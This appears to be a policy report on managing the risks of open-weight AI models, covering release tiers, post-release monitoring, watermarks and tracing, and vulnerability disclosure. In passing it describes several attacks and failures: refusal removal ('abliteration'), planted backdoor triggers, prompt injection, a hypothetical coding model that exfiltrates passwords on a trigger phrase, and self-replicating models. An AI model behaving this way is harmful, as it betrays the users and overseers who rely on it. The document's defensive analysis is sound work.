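He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. In his view, the tests would show whether openness is dangerous for each model, so nobody has to settle the question in advance. He doubts that wide access favours defenders, and his best example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

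The proposal treats open and closed models alike, but a fair test could affect them differently, since a closed model can pass by using filters that users could remove from an open one. That may be the right result, and it would also benefit Anthropic. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part. Otherwise a developer elsewhere could publish a model that had failed the tests or never taken them, and people everywhere could download it. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

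A company can oppose a ban and still take the risk seriously, as OpenAI does. It signed the July letter, and on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

#### The case for tiers

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for common standards that set stricter release conditions for more capable models. Most models would remain free to download, but the weights of some future ones would be available only to verified users with an approved purpose, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases.

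Their best argument for people who value openness is that a single serious attack with an open-weight model could turn the public against all of them, so developers who publish carelessly put everyone else's freedom to publish at risk. They also point out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests in 2025, but DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. A shared standard would stop the least careful developer from setting the level of risk for everyone.

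The restricted tier is the weak point, because weights given only to approved users can leak, as the first Llama model's did. These users could instead run the model on the developer's computers, which would make leaks less likely but remove the privacy and independence that many of them want from open weights.

#### The case from safety research

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI are reluctant to restrict open weights because outside researchers depend on them. According to Thinking Machines, research on open weights has shown that carefully chosen strings of text can defeat refusals, that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal signals, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. These findings also matter to companies that rely on refusals in closed models.

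*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* accepts a large expected death toll for the sake of such research, but it also sets limits. Its author would probably oppose releasing models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Models that significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons would probably be too dangerous as well. For less capable models, the author still expects developers to filter virology out of the training data, test the models properly and campaign for better screening of DNA orders. The essay also calls it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model that may significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision.

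Vetted researchers could do much of this work with private access to the weights, if companies offered it widely and didn't control what the researchers published. Public access can also help people remove safeguards. When researchers discovered that refusals depend on a single direction, they learned how shallow the safeguard was, but they also gave people the method now used to make "abliterated" models.

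## Monitoring and responding after publication

A developer gets no logs from copies of its model that run on other people's machines, so it has to rely on indirect evidence of how they are used. Every source of this evidence leaves out many users, and someone with criminal plans can avoid most of these sources.

The developer's options depend on what it discovers. If the model has a fault that endangers its users, the developer can publish a corrected version, although nobody has to install it. If the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, a corrected version is of little help, because the people who want that ability will keep the old one.

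### What a developer can still see

Downloads are the easiest thing to count, but they are a poor measure of use. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated testing system may download the same file many times a day. The count also leaves out copies that people pass on or get from other sites, and it doesn't show what anyone does with the model.

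The developer can also look at the derivatives that people upload. Hugging Face shows which model a derivative came from if the uploader names it, so the developer can find and test the popular ones and see which are advertised as never refusing. But someone who wants to avoid attention can leave out the original model's name or share the file privately. Honest uploaders can also be careless, as the missing licence terms on many derivatives show. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use usually has no reason to upload it.

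A developer that also hosts the model as a service can see what people try to do with it there. New tricks for getting past refusals and new kinds of fraud may appear on the service first. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable closed models to infer what people might be doing with downloaded copies. However, users of a hosted service know that the provider can watch them, and those with the most to hide will go elsewhere. If abuse on the service falls, the abusers may simply have moved to their own copies.

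Outside researchers can study open weights without asking permission, and they may find faults that the developer missed. Some don't report what they find because they fear legal trouble. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to people who test safeguards in good faith, and put legal or technical obstacles in their way. The developer also won't hear from someone who finds a flaw and decides to exploit or sell it.

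Security companies look for misuse on the open internet. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying publicly reachable models hosted with Ollama, a tool for running language models on one's own machines. Many were variants of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in hundreds of cases someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. The researchers could read the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, in about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harmful activity.

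That is just under 2 per cent of all the models observed, but the researchers couldn't check the instructions given to the other three-quarters. They also saw only machines open to the internet, and an operator can hide from such a scan with a firewall. A harmful model on a machine doesn't prove that its owner is a criminal, because hackers could take over exposed machines and use them for spam or phishing, as the researchers warned. Both companies sell security services and benefit from concern about such threats, but their scan is one of the few large counts of models running outside any developer's control.

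### Tracing copies and derivatives

If investigators find a model with no name on it, they may want to know which released model it came from and how someone has changed it. Several techniques can help:

- Fingerprints. The developer trains the model to answer a secret, unusual prompt with a particular phrase. It can then send that prompt to a suspicious service and look for the phrase, without seeing the weights. An operator can defeat this by filtering out odd prompts or by training the model until it forgets the reply.
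- Watermarks in the text. These are statistical patterns in a model's choice of words. The software that runs the model can add them, but users can switch to other software. A developer can train the pattern into the weights instead, but compressing, fine-tuning or merging the model can make it undetectable.
- Watermarks in the weights. The developer adds a faint pattern to the weights and later looks for it in a suspect copy, for which it needs the copy's weights.
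- Ancestry inference. Researchers compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. They don't need to have marked the original. A fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent, while models that developers trained separately show no such match.

A watermark can be very faint because a model has so many weights. In a simplified version, the developer moves each weight slightly up or down according to a secret random list, then tests whether a suspect model's weights are shifted in the same pattern. Suppose each change is a thousandth of the weights' standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Across a million weights, the match would be only one standard deviation above chance, too little to prove anything. Across a billion weights, it would be about 32 standard deviations above chance (0.001 × √1,000,000,000).

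Small random changes to the model would weaken such a signal only gradually. But if someone trains a new model on the marked model's answers, the new weights won't contain the pattern. Casper and colleagues add that a sophisticated attacker can remove robust watermarks by combining several kinds of modification.

Ancestry inference takes little compute for a single pair of models, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. The methods have mostly dealt with models that have one parent. They have difficulty with models merged from several others, models distilled from one with a different design, and models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

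False alarms would also be a problem at that scale. A test that wrongly flags one unrelated model in 10,000 would flag about 200 of them on a site with two million models. If the site also held 1,000 derivatives and the test found 900 of them, about 18 per cent of the flagged models would be unrelated. The site would therefore need people to check the results before it removed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing tools to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though people can evade it with some effort. It expects the main difficulty to be getting the tools built into the sites that distribute models. Developers have shown little public interest in them so far. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing techniques in the documentation of ten language-model families popular in 2025 or of several image and video generators, though some developers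 may use them without saying so. A match identifies the model but not the person using it.

### What NIST found about monitoring

In March 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The study divides monitoring into six categories, which the last column of the table applies to a model that a company has downloaded and built into a product.

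| Category | What it checks | Who can do it for a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The company that runs it |
| Operations | Whether the service stays reliable | The company that runs it, with its cloud host |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results | The company whose product they use |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | The company that runs it, while outside researchers can test the weights |
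| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | The company that runs it |
| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects the system has on people | No single organisation |

That column does not list the developer of the weights, unless the developer also runs the product. Rao and colleagues also confine their study to AI systems and the components around them, and leave out the spread of models between users. The study is therefore more useful to a company that deploys an open-weight model than to a developer trying to track one. They do list the downstream effects of open-weight models as hard to capture.

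Many monitoring failures happen because information isn't passed on. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies deploying the models monitor their use and report back. Those companies have little incentive to report incidents, and their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent. A developer of open weights may not even know which companies to ask. One workshop participant pointed out that people can fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material and said that many organisations weren't monitoring for it.

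Participants were also unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and what would happen after someone detected a problem. Public databases of AI incidents only partly fill this gap. Each uses its own criteria, and participants thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. Small harms spread across thousands of people may also never be recognised as an incident.

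These findings show which problems practitioners notice, but can't show how common those problems are. The workshops also took place in spring 2025, before any of the releases this assessment covers. NIST (2026) raises open questions about how often organisations should monitor, whether this should depend on the level of risk, and how monitoring relates to auditing. For open weights, part of the answer is to start immediately, since altered copies can appear within days, and to check again whenever a new tool or training method could make the model more capable.

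### Faults that a new version can fix

Some faults harm people who use the model honestly. A model might contain a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model do something harmful. Someone could plant one by slipping examples into the training data, or by fine-tuning a model and uploading the result as an improvement. A model might also regularly write code with security holes, even if nobody intended it to. Or it might follow hostile instructions on a web page instead of its user's instructions.

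The developer of a hosted model can fix a fault for all users at once. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025, outside testers found that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, because every company that runs an open-weight model has to hear about a new version, download it, check that its product still works and switch over.

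Derivatives take longer to correct because their makers have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, and may no longer have the data, money or interest. The developer can help by also publishing its correction as a small file of changes that people can add to a derivative. This may work only on lightly modified models, so the developer should test it on the most popular derivatives first.

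Some fixes don't require new weights. A filter can block a known trigger phrase, and the software around a model can ask the user for approval before running a command or sending a file. These measures are quick to install.

Announcing a fix can also help attackers, as it does in ordinary software. If the developer publishes a trigger phrase, anyone can use it against companies that still run the old version. If the developer keeps the phrase secret, those companies can't check whether their own derivatives respond to it. One compromise is to send the phrase privately to the largest hosts and product makers, give them time to act, and then publish it.

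### Dangerous abilities that nobody can recall

Now suppose researchers discover, two months after a release, that with a new tool the model can break into the control systems of water plants. A new version won't solve this, so the response has to reduce the damage that people can do with the copies they already have:

- The developer warns the people who can defend the target. In this case these are the makers of the control systems and the water companies, who need enough detail to find and close the holes. For a biological danger, the list might include DNA suppliers and public health agencies.
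- It tells the companies that host the model or sell access to it, so that they can add filters, look for suspicious accounts or stop offering it.
- It asks platforms to remove copies that people have altered for the dangerous purpose, and decides whether to withdraw its own copy.
- It informs the authorities. NTIA noted in its 2024 report that several government agencies may have to work together on specific dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that they need secure storage for the research. A developer should find out before release which agency would take its call.
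- It changes the next release. The developer might leave certain data out of the training, set a larger safety margin or keep the next weights private.

Withdrawing the original weights helps most when few people have them. The UK AI Security Institute says halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and a safer replacement can help make the original obsolete. But GLM-5.3 had about 94,000 downloads in its first eight days, so even a withdrawal in the second week could have left tens of thousands of copies in circulation. Withdrawal can also break legitimate services that fetch the weights at startup, and the announcement may alert attackers to the model's value.

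The developer also has to decide how widely to share its warning. Users need to know about a fault such as a hidden trigger so that they can protect themselves. The details of a dangerous ability, however, would help some attackers but few users, so it makes sense to tell defenders first and, until they have had time to act, publish little more than the fact that a problem exists. If the defence takes years, as it might with a biological threat, the details may have to stay private for that long, and the developer should assume that someone else will eventually discover them.

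### A response procedure

A developer needs a procedure for handling vulnerability reports before the first one arrives. Thinking Machines Lab, which published Inkling, sets out its procedure in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The company promises not to pursue or support legal action against researchers who look for security flaws in good faith and follow its rules. If someone else takes them to court, it will take reasonable steps to make known that it authorised their work. It pays no rewards. In return for the legal protection, researchers must take no more data than they need to demonstrate a flaw, and must keep their findings confidential until they and the company have agreed on disclosure.

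The policy covers flaws in the company's own systems and services. It excludes "model safety issues", which go to a separate contact, and generally excludes services that the company doesn't own or control. A researcher who finds a hidden trigger in Inkling's weights can report it to that contact, but the policy's legal promises don't cover the report. Susceptibility to hijacking could be either a security flaw or a safety issue, and participants at the NIST workshops described this confusion. A developer of open weights would do better to accept both kinds of report at one address and make the same legal promises for both.

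The full procedure could have seven steps:

1. Intake. The developer names someone to receive reports and confirms each one promptly. Thinking Machines Lab asks for a summary of the impact, the affected system, the type of flaw and instructions for reproducing it. For open weights, the report should also identify the exact model file, the software and settings used to run it, and any fine-tuning, because many reports will concern derivatives.
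2. Reproduction. Staff repeat the test on the original weights. They need to run it many times, because a model's answers vary. If a fault appears in 2 per cent of attempts, 20 attempts have a 67 per cent chance of missing it (0.98²⁰), while 150 have a 5 per cent chance. Staff also test earlier versions and popular derivatives, to find out where the fault began and how far it has spread.
3. Severity. The developer estimates how much harm the problem could cause, how easily someone could exploit it, how many people it affects and whether anyone is exploiting it already. This is also where it decides whether it is dealing with a fault that it can fix or an ability that it can't recall. A new way around refusals, for example, may be urgent for the hosted version but add little risk for the weights, if altered copies without refusals are already available.
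4. Private notice. The developer tells the largest hosts, product makers and derivative makers, or the relevant defenders, before it tells the public. It agrees a latest date for publication with the person who reported the problem. Otherwise a rule that findings stay confidential until both sides agree could let a developer delay for as long as it likes.
5. Fix or advisory. For a fault, the developer trains a corrected version or builds a filter, then checks that it works against variations of the original problem and hasn't damaged other skills. For a dangerous ability, it writes advice for the people who can protect the likely targets.
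6. Publication. The advisory lists the affected versions and known derivatives, explains what users should do and gives credit to the finder. It should appear on the model's download page, where people who never read the developer's website may still see it.
7. Measurement of uptake. The developer estimates how many people still run the old version and contacts the groups that are slowest to change.

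### One invented fault, from report to uptake

On day 0, a researcher reports that an open-weight coding model sometimes adds a line that sends passwords to an outside server. It does this when the file it is working on contains a certain phrase. By day 2, the developer has reproduced the fault. On day 3, the developer rates it as critical, because an attacker could put the phrase into a popular piece of open-source code and wait for the model to read it.

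On day 4, the developer privately warns the largest hosting companies and sends them a filter that blocks the phrase. It then trains a corrected version, which passes its tests on day 18. On day 21, it publishes the new weights, the filter and an advisory. The table shows how many users are still on the old version 30 and 90 days after publication (days 51 and 111 after the report). All the numbers are invented.

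| How people use the model | Share of all users | Still on the old version after 30 days | Still on the old version after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| With their own copy of the original weights | 30% | 70% | 45% |
| Through a derivative | 20% | 95% | 80% |
| All users | 100% | 45% | 30.5% |

The private warning to hosting companies makes a large difference. If they had learned about the fault from the public advisory and then switched as slowly as people with their own copies, 75 per cent of all users would still have been on the old version after 30 days, and 52 per cent after 90.

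Users of derivatives are only a fifth of all users, but after 90 days they make up more than half of those still on the old version. The developer should therefore direct more of its effort to the makers of popular derivatives after the first month. Some people on the old version will be using the filter, which reduces the danger. If a third of them had installed it within 30 days of publication, 30 per cent of all users would still be exposed on day 30, instead of 45 per cent.

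The developer can't observe these percentages directly. A month's download figures leave out everyone who downloaded the old version earlier and never came back, so even if 90 per cent of downloads in the third month were of the corrected version, many users might not have changed over. The developer would learn more by asking hosting companies how many requests each version handles, checking which derivatives their makers have rebuilt, and having a security company look for old versions on exposed machines. If developers published such estimates after each fix, others could plan with real figures.

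### What platforms, hosts and deploying companies can do

Tse and colleagues see customer checks and monitoring shifting to the platforms that distribute open weights and the companies that deploy them. A platform can remove a model, restrict who may download it or put a warning on its page. It can also find exact copies by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so the platform needs users' reports or tools that trace a model's ancestry to find altered copies.

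Platforms can also speed up a fix. Some software fetches a model by name and takes whatever version is current, so a developer that replaces the file under the same name will reach those users the next time they download it. Careful companies often tie their products to one version because they don't want a model's behaviour to change without warning. They won't get the replacement automatically, so they will need the advisory.

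*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reviews the published documentation of five inference providers, the companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. It found no mention of a compulsory safety filter on every prompt and answer at Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra or Novita AI. Where the companies offered filters, customers could generally choose whether to use them. The companies may have protections that they don't document.

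Running a large model without an inference provider is expensive. RUSI estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model from July 2026 costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. This would stop many small-time criminals from running the largest models. But a one-week rental at the same rate, if available, would cost only £7,000 to £8,000, and smaller models cost much less to run.

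A company that rents out computing power may not see the prompts, but it knows who is paying, which gives governments a possible point of control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Companies that build an open-weight model into a product should keep a list of which version each product uses, including models inside software they have bought. They also need someone to read advisories and a tested way of changing models quickly. Limiting what the model is allowed to do can reduce the harm from undiscovered faults. For example, if a coding assistant can't open outside connections, a hidden trigger can't make the assistant itself send passwords anywhere, although the code it writes still needs checking. According to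 Newsmax, Microsoft says it tests models before release for use with software tools and on self-run machines open to the internet, then watches for new patterns of misuse.

People still disagree about how much of this work is the developer's responsibility. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that laboratories aren't responsible for every later misuse but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm, document risks and provide tools and guidance. Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibilities and how people might report misuse, and pointed to its safety tools and guide for Llama developers. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question. Regardless of who is legally responsible, a developer will find out about problems sooner if it gives people an address for reports.

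### What the police can do

RUSI finds that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a Cambodia-based scam network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. But as with cyberattacks, such cases are easier to discover when a provider has logs.

RUSI argues that the UK should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. This would give police, policymakers and researchers time to develop guidance, skills and working relationships. It is a reasonable precaution even if criminal use is still rare, because investigators can't recover evidence that nobody kept, and guidance takes few resources to write.

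The main UK law in this area, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, covers the interception of communications, access to records about them and the hacking of devices. How useful these powers are depends on where a suspect runs the model. An inference provider may have payment details, login records and perhaps prompts, but it may be abroad or keep few records. A company that rents out machines may know only who the customer is and when the machines ran. If the suspect owns the hardware, there may be no company to ask, and the police would have to seize the machine or hack into it.

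A seized machine may hold the only evidence of which model a criminal used and how it had been changed. Investigators should therefore preserve the model files, system prompts and conversation records along with the other evidence. Where the case allows, they should also tell the developer and the hosting platforms which version was on the machine, so that they can look for other copies.
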